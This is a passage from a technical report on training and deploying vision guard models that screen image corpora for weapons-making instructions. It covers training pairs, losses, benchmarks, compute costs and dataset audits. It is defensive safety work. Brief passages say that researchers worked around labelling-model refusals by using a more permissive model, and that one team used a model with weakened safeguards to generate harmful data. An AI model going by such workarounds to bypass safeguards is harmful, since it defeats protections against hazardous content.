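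To make training data, Piao and colleagues edited unsafe pictures from LlavaGuard's training set into closely matching safe ones, the same method used for SafeEditBench. Training on the edited pairs raised their model's overall score on SafeEditBench from 45.6 to 49.4. They also wanted to turn safe pictures into unsafe ones, but the editor, Google's Nano Banana, refuses to generate explicitly harmful content.

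For weapons-making content, turning a violating drawing into a harmless one is safer than the reverse, and it is also the direction the editor allows. Someone can make the harmless version by removing the measurements, step numbers and part names. These edits may leave smudges or blank patches, though, and a model could learn to treat those as a sign of safety. Making similar edits to irrelevant parts of some violating drawings, without changing their labels, should help prevent this.

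An earlier classifier's mistakes are another good source of training images. Google's team looked for image descriptions that the older, text-only ShieldGemma and a much larger Gemini-based grader classified differently, and generated pictures from them. *ShieldGemma 2* reports that adding these borderline pictures raised precision on dangerous content from 91.8% to 95.6%, and recall from 90.9% to 91.9%. The main benefit was fewer false alarms, which is what a curator needs most. A developer could get a similar effect by running a first version of the weapons-making classifier over repair manuals, patents and craft books, then adding the harmless pages it flags to the training set.

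### Using less hazardous material

Most of the training images don't have to show weapons. A model can learn what counts as instructions from images of bicycle repair or model aircraft building, with rules that forbid instructions for one activity and allow them for another. The developer would then need a smaller set of real weapons-making images to connect "instructions" with "weapons", though how small that set can be is an open question.

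The training images probably don't need real measurements. The classifier has to notice that a drawing gives dimensions and quantities, but it doesn't need to check whether they are correct. A developer could replace them with meaningless values and still label the drawing as violating, which would make the collection much less useful to anyone who stole it. Some images would still be hazardous, because the shape of a part can be informative without numbers.

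Generating new violating images is less attractive. Google's approach of producing 10,000 images per rule suits scenes of violence, where accuracy does no harm. But an accurate generated drawing of how to make a weapon would be a new hazard, and an inaccurate one would be no better than an existing drawing with its numbers replaced. SingGuard went further for text, using a model with weakened safeguards to write harmful requests and replies. There is no good reason to do that with weapons-making instructions when the aim is to find pictures already on the web.

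### Who can label the images

Labels can come from people, models or both. Helff and colleagues had people grade every LlavaGuard image on a four-point scale from "highly unsafe" to "generally safe". Google's team used Gemini and a few worked examples to avoid extensive human labelling. The SingGuard team kept a label only if several open models agreed on it, and reports that these labels were over 90% accurate on a set that people had checked.

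For weapons-making, it makes sense to combine simple attribute checks with specialist judgment. A model or a trained annotator can tell whether a drawing has numbered steps, but judging whether someone could build from it takes a firearms examiner, an explosives specialist or a chemist, depending on the weapon. These specialists are expensive and hard to find. Checking the simple attributes first would mean they don't have to review most of the collection, because an image with no steps, measurements or connections passes regardless of the specialist's opinion.

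Agreement between models is a poor substitute for that expertise. Three models can all label a picture of a weapon part as a harmless metal bracket because none of them recognises it. A specialist should therefore check a random sample of the unanimous labels as well as the disputed ones.

Copying SingGuard's filter exactly would also be a mistake. SingGuard discarded samples that failed the check on whether the content was safe or unsafe, which is sensible with millions of samples to spare. In a weapons-making set, the disputed images are likely to be the cutaways and half-labelled drawings that the classifier most needs to learn from.

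Labelling models may also refuse. Piao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL tended to describe harmful pictures vaguely, without explicit details, so they had a more permissive model, Gemma 27B, add them. Narrow questions such as "Does this image give measurements?" may cause fewer refusals, because the one-word answer contains nothing dangerous. The labelling software should record a refusal as a missing answer, since treating it as "no" would mark the most alarming pictures as harmless.

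Running an open model on the developer's own machines is safer than sending the images to an online service. The images stay in one place, and no provider can mistake the work for an attempt to build a weapon.

### Training on one image under two rules

Once the labels are ready, a developer could fine-tune a model on the weapons-making rule alone, but training on a single rule doesn't teach the model to use the rule's text. Piao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the most permissive of their five policies, under which every image is safe. The resulting model also classified every image as safe under the other four policies.

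Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard in two stages to base its answers on the rules it is given. In the first stage, each example combined an image with seven rules, one for each area of risk. The correct output was "false" if the image broke none of the rules, or "true" with the number of a broken rule if it did. The researchers shuffled the rules and changed their names and numbers between examples so that the model couldn't rely on a rule's position or label.

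The second stage used 1,908 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair have the same image and concern the same area of risk, but one rule blocks the image and the other permits it. The pair loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce, compares the model's scores for "true" in the two cases:

pair loss = max(0, m − [s(block) − s(permit)])

Here s(block) is the score for "true" under the rule that blocks the image, s(permit) is the score under the rule that permits it, and m is the margin by which s(block) should exceed s(permit).

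Suppose the image is a labelled assembly drawing of a weapon and the margin is 1. One rule forbids weapons-making instructions, and the other forbids only pictures of injuries. If the model gives "true" a score of 2.0 under the first rule and 1.6 under the second, the gap is 0.4 and the loss is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Changing the rule has little effect on the score. If training moves the scores to 2.3 and 0.9, the gap is 1.4, which exceeds the margin, so the loss is zero.

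The pair loss can't do the whole job, because it measures only the gap. If any score above 0 leads to a flag, scores of 2.3 and 0.9 mean that the model still flags the drawing under both rules. The full loss therefore has three more terms:

total loss = answer loss + λ₁ × label loss + λ₂ × pair loss + λ₃ × category loss

The answer loss trains the model to produce the exact output text, the label loss trains it to give the correct verdict, and the category loss trains it to name the right area of risk. The λ values set the weight of each term, and changing them moderately made little difference to the results.

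The next table gives the average F1 on PolicyShiftBench after each version of the training.

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, rules always presented the same way | 64.6 | 65.7 |
| First stage, rules shuffled | 65.8 | 72.9 |
| Both stages, without the pair loss | 56.1 | 59.2 |
| Both stages, with the pair loss | 66.7 | 76.9 |

Without the pair loss, the second stage made both models worse than they were after the first. So the extra examples didn't help by themselves, even though each image came with a rule that blocked it and a rule that permitted it.

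The gains from the pair loss are more uneven than they appear in the table. For the 7B model, the second stage raised the Policy Shift Score on held-out policies from 57.5 to 70.4 but lowered it on familiar ones from 83.1 to 73.8. Shuffling the rules had earlier lowered the held-out score by 9.7 points, so the complete recipe scores only about three points higher than plain fine-tuning on those policies. The 3B model gained nothing on held-out policies from the second stage. A developer who wants to use pairs should start with a 7B model and compare it with a plainly fine-tuned version.

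Training the 7B model to reason before answering lowered its average F1 from 72.9 to 64.0 in the first stage and made its outputs longer.

The attributes make pairs for weapons-making easy to produce, since the same labels give different verdicts under different rules:

| Image | Rule that blocks it | Rule that permits it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled assembly drawing of a weapon | No weapons-making instructions | No pictures of injuries |
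| Rifle in a museum case | No visible weapons | No weapons-making instructions |
| Furniture instructions | No furniture-making instructions | No weapons-making instructions |

The museum rifle and the furniture instructions teach the model to keep depictions of weapons and harmless procedures under the weapons-making rule. LlavaGuard's training data had no examples of a new rule forbidding something that the default policy allows, and the rules in the middle column would provide them.

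SingGuard creates similar contrasts by widening a policy rule, narrowing it or adding an exception, then relabeling the same content under the edited rule. It also varies how much of the policy the model receives, from the full taxonomy down to one rule. Single-rule examples are the most useful here, because a curator looking for weapons-making instructions will probably put only the weapons rule in the prompt.

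### What fine-tuning can cost

Fine-tuning can damage a model's existing abilities. QwenGuard-7B is Qwen2.5-VL-7B after ordinary fine-tuning on LlavaGuard's data. Piao and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train the same base model on the same data, then compared the result with QwenGuard-7B and the base model.

| Test | Before safety training | QwenGuard-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | SafeGuard-VL, reinforcement learning only |
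|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard's own test | 57.08 | 84.57 | 71.78 |
| UnsafeBench | 41.71 | 43.56 | 62.39 |
| BLINK, a test of visual perception | 54.66 | 12.05 | 53.60 |
| Average of four general tests, including BLINK | 56.92 | 35.98 | 57.02 |

QwenGuard scored 12% on BLINK, well below what guessing should score on multiple-choice questions. The model must often have failed to give a usable answer, as when it responded to a question about cars with a safety verdict in JSON. It may therefore still have some of the ability it appears to have lost, but in a form that is hard to elicit.

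Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a prepared answer word for word. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and earns a reward when the verdict is right. SafeGuard-VL's version has the model write a group of answers to the same question and scores each one against the rest:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

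If two of four answers have the right verdict, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with an average and standard deviation of 0.5. The right answers get an advantage of +1, which makes similar answers more likely, and the wrong ones get −1. If all four are right, the model stays as it is. Training only changes the relative likelihood of answers the model would have written anyway, so it disturbs the model's other behaviour less.

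Reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's general ability than ordinary fine-tuning, but it also improves classification less. SafeGuard-VL scored 13 points below QwenGuard on LlavaGuard's test. In another experiment, Piao and colleagues trained and tested on the strictest of their five policies. Ordinary fine-tuning raised F1 from 70 to 84, while reinforcement learning raised it only to 73. Keeping general ability also doesn't guarantee that a model follows changing rules, since SafeGuard-VL had a Policy Shift Score of only 4 on PolicyShiftBench.

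Ordinary fine-tuning with pairs of rules looks like the better first choice for a classifier that will apply one weapons-making rule to a corpus. The developer should run a general vision test before and after training, preferably with questions about labels and diagrams. If the score drops sharply, reinforcement learning is the obvious alternative.

The full SafeGuard-VL recipe has a captioning stage before the reinforcement learning, but captioning is much less suitable for training a guard model on weapons-making content. It is meant to teach the model to describe harmful content before judging it. Qwen2.5-VL captioned about 100,000 images, Gemma 27B added the harmful details that were missing, and Piao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the result. This raised F1 on UnsafeBench to 67.0, compared with 53.2 for training on captions without the added details. Reinforcement learning then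 raised F1 to 72.2, but the average on the general tests fell by about four points over the two stages.

A detailed caption of a weapons-making drawing would put the instructions into words, and training on many such captions would teach the guard model to write such instructions. The small guard model would then contain the knowledge that the developer is trying to keep out of a larger one. The developer could avoid this by using captions that name only the type of information, such as "a parts diagram with dimensions", or by skipping this training stage, as in the version in the table.

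### Testing on rules and images left out of training

A test set that resembles the training set will overstate the model's performance, as LlavaGuard's own test did when QwenGuard scored 84.57 on it. Song and colleagues kept all test images out of training and reserved 12 policies for testing. One of these, for an identity-checking service, reversed the usual privacy rule by blocking every image without an identity document or bank card. PolicyShiftGuard-7B was right in only 15% of the privacy cases, all of which used this policy, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview was right in 92%.

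Every training rule blocked something visible in the picture, so the model had apparently learned to look for a forbidden object and pass the image if it found none. A weapons-making classifier could learn a similar shortcut, such as looking for a weapon and then for numbers. The test should therefore include at least one rule structured differently from those in training, even if nobody plans to use it for screening.

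For weapons-making, a developer should hold out several things:

- **Whole documents.** Pages from the same manual share fonts, layout and drawing style. If some pages are in training and others in the test, the model may just recognise the manual. An edited image should always stay on the same side of the split as its original.
- **One type of weapon.** A model that has trained only on firearms may treat "weapon" as meaning "firearm".
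- **One harmless craft.** If furniture instructions are in the training data, the furniture test from the previous section no longer measures anything, and the developer needs another stand-in, such as bicycles.

Evaluations should report results for clear and borderline images separately. On LlavaGuard's test, the 7B model had a balanced accuracy of 94% on images that annotators graded as clearly safe or unsafe, and 88% on the rest. Helff and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels keep accuracy below 100% even on the clear images. The gap will probably be wider for weapons-making content, where the borderline images are drawings that even specialists may disagree about.

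### Keeping the collection safe

A labelled set of weapons-making images is more dangerous than the same images scattered across the web, because specialists have checked them and sorted them by how usable they are. Such a set is close to a manual, and anyone who stole it could use the label "a viewer could carry out a step from it" to find the most useful images. Laws on possessing this material differ between countries, so a developer should get legal advice before collecting any.

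The simplest protection is to keep less usable weapons-making information in the fine-tuning data. Instructions for harmless crafts can stand in for some of the real instructions, and the measurements in others can be replaced. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, it may be best to use only these substitutes. The remaining images belong on encrypted storage away from the main training data, with access for a few named people and a date for deletion.

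Sharing the set is harder to justify than sharing other safety data. Piao and colleagues plan to release their model and test data only to people who request access. Where image licences forbid redistribution, Song and colleagues suggest releasing labels and instructions for finding the originals. With weapons-making images, those instructions would lead people to hazardous material. A developer could instead publish the attribute questions, the rules and the harmless stand-in images, which would let others repeat most of the work.

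The finished classifier also needs protection. Helff and colleagues warn that someone could use LlavaGuard to collect unsafe content instead of removing it. Anyone with a large web crawl could use a good classifier for weapons-making content to search it efficiently, so releasing the weights openly would help the people the classifier was built to hinder.

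## Speed and cost over a billion images

A classifier that applies the weapons-making rule well may still be too slow or expensive to run on a whole corpus. Latency, the time it takes to judge one image, matters in a chat because a user is waiting. A curator cares about throughput, the number of images it judges per hour on one GPU (the type of processor that runs these models). Curators can raise throughput by batching, or processing many images together on the GPU. Most published figures are times per image, so a well-run screening job should cost less than an estimate based on them, though the difference varies a lot between models.

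### Published running times

Helff and colleagues report that LlavaGuard 0.5B takes 0.075 seconds per image on one A100. They call it 347% faster than the 7B version, so the 7B would take 0.34 seconds per image if they mean 4.47 times as fast, or 0.26 seconds if they mean 3.47 times.

Song and colleagues measured latency for a wider range of models on PolicyShiftBench, where each item has one image and seven rules. They ran each open model on a single 80 GB A100. The table shows both sets of times and the total for a billion images, at a GPU price of $2.95 per hour.

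| Model | Seconds per image | GPU-hours for a billion images | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard 0.5B | 0.075 | 20,800 | $61,000 |
| ShieldGemma 2 (4B) | 0.134 | 37,200 | $110,000 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 0.164 | 45,500 | $134,000 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 0.212 | 58,800 | $173,000 |
| LlavaGuard 7B | 0.26 or 0.34 | 72,300 or 93,100 | $213,000 or $275,000 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 0.278 | 77,200 | $228,000 |
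| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 3.30 | 917,000 | $2.7 million |
| Qwen3.5-4B, with reasoning | 20.3 | 5.6 million | $16.6 million |

The last two models write out their reasoning before they answer. GuardReasoner-VL-7B is a guard model trained to do this, and Qwen3.5-4B is a small general model with an optional reasoning mode. Qwen3.5-4B takes 0.089 seconds with reasoning switched off, so reasoning makes it more than 200 times slower.

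A hundred GPUs would classify a billion images in about nine days with LlavaGuard 0.5B, 32 days with Llama Guard 4 and just over a year with GuardReasoner-VL-7B. For a dataset the size of LAION-5B, all the figures would be nearly six times as high. An hour of video sampled at one frame every ten seconds has 360 frames. One GPU would classify them in 27 seconds with LlavaGuard 0.5B, for about 2 cents, or in 100 seconds with Llama Guard 4, for about 8 cents.

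Running the model takes only part of the total time. Song and colleagues recorded 12 to 13 minutes for PolicyShiftGuard-7B to process 2,000 items, or 0.36 to 0.39 seconds each, more than twice the time in the table. Some of the extra time was probably spent loading the model, which hardly matters over a billion images. But the curator also has to fetch every image from storage, decompress it and resize it. If that work is too slow, the GPU sits idle while the curator still pays for it.

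GPT-5.4 took about 1 second per item in the same tests, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview took about 6. Those times can't be converted into GPU-hours because both models run on their developers' servers.

### What a GPU-hour costs

The price in the table is for an H100, the generation after the A100, and comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which gives it as of November 28. Two other measures are close to it. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which explains an hourly index of rental prices, shows $2.82. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that mid-October deals averaged $2.74, below the median advertised rate of $3.53.

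Prices differ much more between individual providers. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists rates from $1.49 on the marketplace Vast.ai to $6.98 on Microsoft's Azure. The same job could cost half the table's figure or more than twice as much. Prices also change quickly. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 per hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

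Another reason the dollar figures are probably too high is that they combine A100 running times with an H100 price. An H100 can do about three times as many calculations per second, so the job should take fewer hours on H100s, although real programs rarely speed up by the full factor of three.

Newer chips may not be a better deal for this work. EconoTimes puts the B200 at $9.52 per hour, so it would have to process more than 3.2 times as many images per hour as an H100 to be worth renting. SemiAnalysis lists the B200 at $3.68 per hour in an entry dated April 2026. The price may have risen since, or the two sources may measure it differently, so a current quote would help anyone considering a B200.

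Spending $100,000 or $200,000 on screening is a small expense for a company that trains large models, but the cost becomes a serious obstacle when the classifier writes long answers.

### Short answers

A language model can process its whole input at once, but it generates its output one token at a time. For each token, the GPU has to read all of the model's parameters from memory. The parameters of a 7B model usually take up about 14 gigabytes, and an A100 can read about 2,000 gigabytes per second, so each token takes at least 7 milliseconds.

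A rationale of 100 tokens therefore adds at least 0.7 seconds per image when the model processes one image at a time. Over a billion images, that comes to 194,000 GPU-hours, or about $570,000, and almost all of the rationales would be for harmless images that nobody will review. LlavaGuard writes its rating first, so a curator can stop the output there without affecting the rating, then rerun the model on flagged images to get rationales for the reviewers.

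The same arithmetic suggests that LlavaGuard's published times don't describe full answers written for one image at a time. In 0.34 seconds, a 7B model on an A100 could write at most 48 tokens, even if reading the image took no time. A complete LlavaGuard answer is probably longer. Helff and colleagues may have batched the images or left out the rationales. They also say that the small model's advantage grows with more GPU memory, which is consistent with batching because more memory allows larger batches. If they did batch the images, LlavaGuard's times are already shorter for that reason, and comparing them directly with the PolicyShiftBench times is unfair to the other models.

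PolicyShiftGuard-7B usually answers in five tokens or fewer and takes 164 milliseconds, compared with 273 milliseconds for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general model it was trained from. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to the shorter output.

Using only the probability of the first token, as with ShieldGemma 2's "Yes" or "No" score, saves a little more time. Generating four fewer tokens at 7 milliseconds each would save PolicyShiftGuard-7B about 28 milliseconds, or a sixth of its time. It spends nearly all of the remaining time processing the image and the rules.

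### Batching

When a GPU processes 50 images together, it reads the model's parameters once per output token for the whole batch instead of once for each image. Batching therefore makes long answers much cheaper, but it helps less with reading the input, which already keeps a GPU fairly busy with calculations.

The GPU's speed sets a rough lower limit on the time per image, even with large batches. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads. If an image and its policy come to 1,500 tokens, a 7B model needs about 21 trillion operations to read them. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations per second, so each image takes at least 0.067 seconds.

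GPUs rarely reach their maximum speed. At half that speed, the time would be 0.13 seconds, not far below the 0.164 seconds PolicyShiftGuard-7B takes without optimisation. Batching is therefore unlikely to make a 7B model with one-word answers ten times cheaper to run on the same hardware.

A 0.5B model would process the same 1,500 tokens in about 0.005 seconds at full speed, not counting the time a separate network takes to convert the image into tokens. At that rate, fetching and resizing the images would probably become the bottleneck.

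### Caching the policy or the image

Every request in a screening job contains the same policy, so processing it a billion times seems wasteful. Caching stores the results of processing a piece of text so that later requests can reuse them. But those results depend on everything earlier in the prompt, so a standard cache works only for the opening text that all requests share.

SingGuard's usual prompt puts the policy before the image, so the policy can be cached and reused across images. ShieldGemma 2's prompt puts the image first, and *ShieldGemma 2* recommends caching the image when checking it against several rules. This saves no computation for a curator with a single weapons-making rule. Moving the rule ahead of the image would let the rule be cached, but the model was trained with the image first, so the change could make it less accurate.

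Caching a policy saves more processing when the policy is longer. If the policy has 1,000 tokens and the image has 500, caching avoids up to two thirds of the input processing. The sample weapons-making rule has only about 110 words, so caching it saves little unless the curator adds many exceptions and examples.

Caching the image becomes useful if the curator splits the weapons-making rule into separate rules for firearms, explosives and weapons of mass destruction. Ant Group found that SingGuard was more reliable when it checked rules separately, but this normally requires a full run for each rule. *SingGuard* introduces a method called Rule Isolation Mask, which processes the image once and checks every rule in the same run. It puts the image first and all the rules after it, then blocks the model from using one rule while it checks another.

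With 30 rules, this made the 2B model more than five times faster than checking the rules one by one. The speedup would be smaller with three rules, and couldn't exceed a factor of three.

### Smaller models

LlavaGuard 0.5B costs less than a third as much to run as the 7B version, but its recall is lower, at 86.7% against 91.4%.

If 100,000 of a billion images violate the rule and both recall figures hold for them, the small model would miss about 13,300 and the large one about 8,600. At the table's prices, the large model costs $150,000 to $210,000 more to run, or about $32 to $45 for each additional violating image it catches. That seems cheap for a set of weapons-making instructions but expensive for one blurry diagram. Neither model's recall has been measured on weapons-making images, so the actual figure could be very different.

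A smaller model doesn't always save much time. PolicyShiftGuard's 3B version takes 129 milliseconds, about a fifth less than the 7B, but its Policy Shift Score on policies held out of training is 50.5, compared with 70.4 for the 7B. For a newly written rule, the time saved isn't worth the lower score.

Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can narrow the gap between them. *SingGuard* reports that distillation raised the 2B model's average F1 on image tests from 0.876 to 0.903, close to the 8B model's 0.910. Before distillation, the 2B model performed worst on newly added rules, exceptions and rare kinds of harm. A weapons-making rule involves all three, so a curator should test the small model on that rule rather than rely on its average F1.

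### When reasoning is worth paying for

SingGuard's three modes show how much extra computation helps. *SingGuard* doesn't name the hardware used for these times, so they aren't directly comparable with the A100 times. The last column covers the cases in which an added rule forbids something the default policy allows, as a weapons-making rule would.

| Mode | Seconds per item | Average F1 on images | Accuracy with rules supplied at run time | Accuracy when a new rule forbids the item |
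|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.43 | 0.906 | 72.0% | 54.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.67 | 0.910 | 73.8% | 56.3% |
| Slow | 7.28 | 0.912 | 74.2% | 57.0% |

Slow mode takes 17 times as long as fast mode and scores less than three points higher on new restrictions. It still misses 43% of them. Running it on a billion images would take about 2 million GPU-hours and cost about $6 million at the H100 price, assuming one GPU per item.

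Hybrid mode, which reasons only when its first answer is uncertain, gets most of that small gain and takes about 50% longer than fast mode. The average times imply that it used reasoning on between 3.5% and 9% of items. The share could be lower in a web crawl, which has fewer borderline pictures. The curator can adjust the processing time by changing the confidence threshold.

Stopping early can miss harmful images because a model can be confident and wrong. If it mistakes an unlabelled weapon part for an ordinary bracket, it will probably answer "safe" with high confidence and skip the reasoning stage. Ant Group acknowledges that the confidence scores may be unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of data. A curator can check for such errors by running slow mode on a random sample of the images that hybrid mode passed quickly.

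Reasoning helps general models more than it helps SingGuard. It raised Qwen3.5-4B's average Policy Shift Score from 4.4 to 17.8 but lowered its F1 from 47.4 to 31.6. GuardReasoner-VL-7B scored only 10.5 on policy shifts despite taking 3.3 seconds per image. PolicyShiftGuard-7B, which doesn't use reasoning, scored 72.1 in a twentieth of that time. For a billion images, it makes more sense to train a model once on changing rules than to run reasoning on every image.

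Lengthening the policy is a much cheaper way to help a model with an unfamiliar rule than having it write out its reasoning. By the same arithmetic, reading 1,000 more tokens of definitions and examples takes a 7B model on an A100 at least 0.045 seconds per image, which adds about $37,000 over a billion images. Writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning takes at least 7 seconds per image when images are processed one at a time, or $5.7 million in total. Batching narrows that gap, and caching can remove most of the cost of the longer policy. Cost is therefore little reason to leave out a useful exception, as long as tests show that the model follows it.

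### Using a cheap model first

A curator can also run a fast classifier on everything and a slow one only on the images that the fast one flags. The time per image is then:

average time = time of the fast model + share flagged × time of the slow model

If LlavaGuard 0.5B screens a billion images and passes 2% of them to SingGuard's slow mode, the total is about 61,000 GPU-hours, or $181,000, compared with $6 million for running slow mode on every image. Passing on 10% would raise the cost to about $660,000.

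Running the slower, more accurate model only on images the fast model flags saves compute but lowers recall, because images the fast model misses are never checked again. If the fast model catches 87% of violating images and the slow one confirms 90% of those, the pair catches 78%. Lowering the fast model's flagging threshold recovers some of the loss, and the slow model then removes many of the extra false alarms. The first pass also needs a rule broad enough to cover diagrams and step-by-step pictures in general, because a rule limited to visible weapons would miss drawings of individual parts.

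Flagging also helps with large technical drawings. Judging a picture both whole and in six pieces takes seven classifier runs instead of one. Doing this for every image would make the job seven times as expensive, but doing it only for the 2% that look like diagrams or scanned pages adds about 12% to the cost.

### Measuring throughput before the full run

Because image size, policy length and output length all affect the cost, a short trial on the actual corpus is a better guide than any published time. The curator should take perhaps 10,000 images, use the final rule and output format, and increase the batch size until the number of images per second stops rising. The cost of the full job follows from that number:

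GPU-hours for a billion images = 277,778 ÷ images per second on one GPU

LlavaGuard 0.5B's published time works out to 13.3 images per second, which gives the 20,800 hours in the table. At 40 images per second, a billion images would take about 6,900 hours and cost about $20,500.

The trial should also compare the verdicts before and after each shortcut, because timing alone would not show whether the shortcut causes errors. For example, shrinking the images may double the throughput but make the labels on a drawing unreadable.

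## Checking the results on real datasets before removing anything

A fast classifier that needs little compute can still flag the wrong pictures. Several groups have run guard models over whole image collections, and their experience suggests what a curator should check before deleting anything.

### LlavaGuard's audits

Helff and colleagues used LlavaGuard to audit ImageNet's 1.3 million images. It put 105,000 of them in a harm category and rated 20,000 unsafe. Of the 36,000 images in the weapons and substances category, it rated 11,000 unsafe.

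They also ran Llava, the general model without safety training. It flagged 23,000 images, close to LlavaGuard's 20,000, but these included only 22% of the images LlavaGuard had flagged. Both models flagged about 4,400 images, and only one flagged each of about 34,000 others, so a plausible total is weak evidence that a classifier has found the right images.

Helff and colleagues did similar audits of CC12M (captioned pictures from the web), COCO and Stylebreeder (AI-generated art). To check LlavaGuard's answers on collections like these, they asked three colleagues to review 105 images each. The reviewers agreed with 88% of the ratings, 87% of the categories and 81% of the rationales.

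These rates probably overstate the model's accuracy. The reviewers, who were not safety specialists, saw LlavaGuard's answer beside each image before giving their own. Choosing "correct" took them straight to the next image, while "incorrect" opened three more menus. The images were also chosen at random, so most were probably harmless and easy to classify. A random sample of 105 ImageNet images would include only one or two that LlavaGuard rated unsafe.

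Reviewing only the images a model flags measures its precision but not its recall. Even if reviewers checked all 11,000 ImageNet images that LlavaGuard rated unsafe in the weapons and substances category and agreed with every label, the dataset could still contain thousands of violations that LlavaGuard missed.

Checking a random sample of the images the classifier passed is of limited use because violations are so rare. If reviewers look at 3,000 of these images and find no violations, they can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 0.1%. That could still mean up to about 1,300 missed images in ImageNet, or a million in a corpus of a billion. Measuring recall requires a set of images already known to violate the rule.

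Even perfect recall in these audits would say little about weapons-making, because they did not look for procedural hazards.

### Datasets that guard models have screened

The closest public example of screening training data with a guard model is *No Safe Dose*, in which Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran LlavaGuard 7B on 7.94 million AI-generated images. This took about 370 GPU-hours, or 0.17 seconds per image. LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 images (1.2%) and put 37.5% of those in the weapons and substances category.

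They then ran three other classifiers on the same images, and all four on 1.5 million real photographs from the web. The last column below shows how often each classifier flagged the output of an image generator trained on the filtered data. Nine in ten prompts in that test were attempts to get unsafe pictures.

| Classifier | Generated training images flagged | Web photographs flagged | Generator's output flagged |
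|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard 7B | 1.21% | 0.94% | 16.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 1.72% | 1.07% | 19.3% |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 2.43% | 1.18% | 9.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 12.76% | 3.38% | 9.2% |

Llama Guard 3 Vision's results look wrong. The other three classifiers flagged the generator's output 4 to 14 times as often as the training images, as expected with prompts like these. Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged the output less often than the training images, so many of its flags on the training images are probably false alarms. In the earlier Darmstadt test, it flagged almost nothing. The two set-ups may have used different prompts, but either way, a curator can't rely on a published flag rate for this model.

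Disagreement between classifiers can help find missed images. All three of the other classifiers flagged 7,122 of the 7.85 million images that LlavaGuard had passed. At ten seconds each, one person could review those in about 20 hours. This won't find types of images that all four classifiers miss, which may well include assembly drawings.

Friedrich and colleagues also trained the same image generator with and without the flagged images. Filtering lowered the share of unsafe output from 20.6% to 16.6%. Unsafe output in the weapons and substances category fell only from 3.7% to 2.9%, even though that category accounted for more of the removed images than any other. Nudity fell from 4.5% to 2.7%. They suspect that the generator can compose unsafe images from what it learned from safe ones.

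Instructions may be different, because working out a missing procedure from ordinary pictures is probably harder than drawing a gun in someone's hand. *No Safe Dose* tested only whether the generator's pictures were unsafe, not whether a model could explain how to make anything.

One smaller test suggests that partial filtering gives less than a proportional benefit. The share of unsafe output was 20.0% with all the flagged images in the training data, 18.4% with half of them and 15.6% with none, so removing half achieved only about a third of the reduction from removing them all. If weapons-making images work the same way, a classifier with 50% recall would give less than half the benefit of removing every such image.

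The photographs in the table came from MONET, a public collection that had already been through safety filtering. According to *MONET* (2026), its developers removed 1.29 million images that an earlier safety review of LAION had flagged. They then ran three "not safe for work" (NSFW) detectors and deleted another 1.19 million images that at least one of them flagged. *MONET* doesn't mention a filter for weapons. In *No Safe Dose*, 6.1% of the MONET photographs received a flag from at least one of the four classifiers, so a collection that passes one set of filters can still get many flags from another.

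MONET's developers finished by searching for missed images. They took a few known NSFW pictures, used a vision model to find the 100 most similar images left in the collection, and inspected those by hand, finding nothing harmful. A curator could do the same with a few weapons-making drawings, which should find missed images far more efficiently than random sampling.

*SafeVision* (2025) describes a search for unsafe images to train a guard model on. A fast classifier first sorted LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images, into ten unsafe categories. Four vision-language models then checked each candidate, and the developers kept only those that all four confirmed. Requiring all four to agree gives cleaner labels but misses more unsafe images, so it suits a training set. MONET's rule of acting on any single flag is better for removal when missing an unsafe image is worse than flagging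 a safe one.

### What developers disclose

Companies that train large commercial models reveal much less about how they filter images:

- **GPT-6 Astra.** According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the training data includes more than a billion images, among them diagrams, and patent and technical repositories were among the main sources for its web crawl. OpenAI filtered the images for "quality, safety, and multimodal understanding". To remove illegal content, it may use keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with fingerprints of known illegal ones. The document does not mention weapons.
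- **Gemini 3 Pro.** Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes filtering of text and other kinds of data for pornographic, violent and child-abuse material. A filter for violence would probably miss assembly drawings.
- **Gemini Omni Flash.** For this video model, Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* mentions filtering training videos for "compliance, safety, and quality" but names no specific hazards.
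- **Beam.** The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers filtering for NSFW content and personal data, and promises "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" in future.

OpenAI said in 2024 that weapons of mass destruction were a target of its general data filters for GPT-4o. That statement is still the closest to what a curator would want to know.

None of this proves that the companies don't filter images for weapons knowledge. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI called them "incredibly secretive" about their training data, which she attributed to competition and copyright concerns. The article also quotes OpenAI as saying that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of its open-weight model's training data, but that model handles only text.

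There is therefore no published image filter for weapons-making instructions that a curator can copy or compare against, so the curator needs a separate test of whether the classifier works.

### A test with four groups of images

The test sorts images by two questions: whether the picture shows a weapon, and whether it contains usable instructions for making one.

| | Usable weapons-making instructions | No such instructions |
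|---|---|---|
| **Weapon shown** | A labelled assembly drawing of a weapon | A rifle in a museum case, soldiers firing |
| **No weapon shown** | Numbered steps, or one part with measurements, plus text that reveals the purpose | Furniture instructions, a metalworking lesson |

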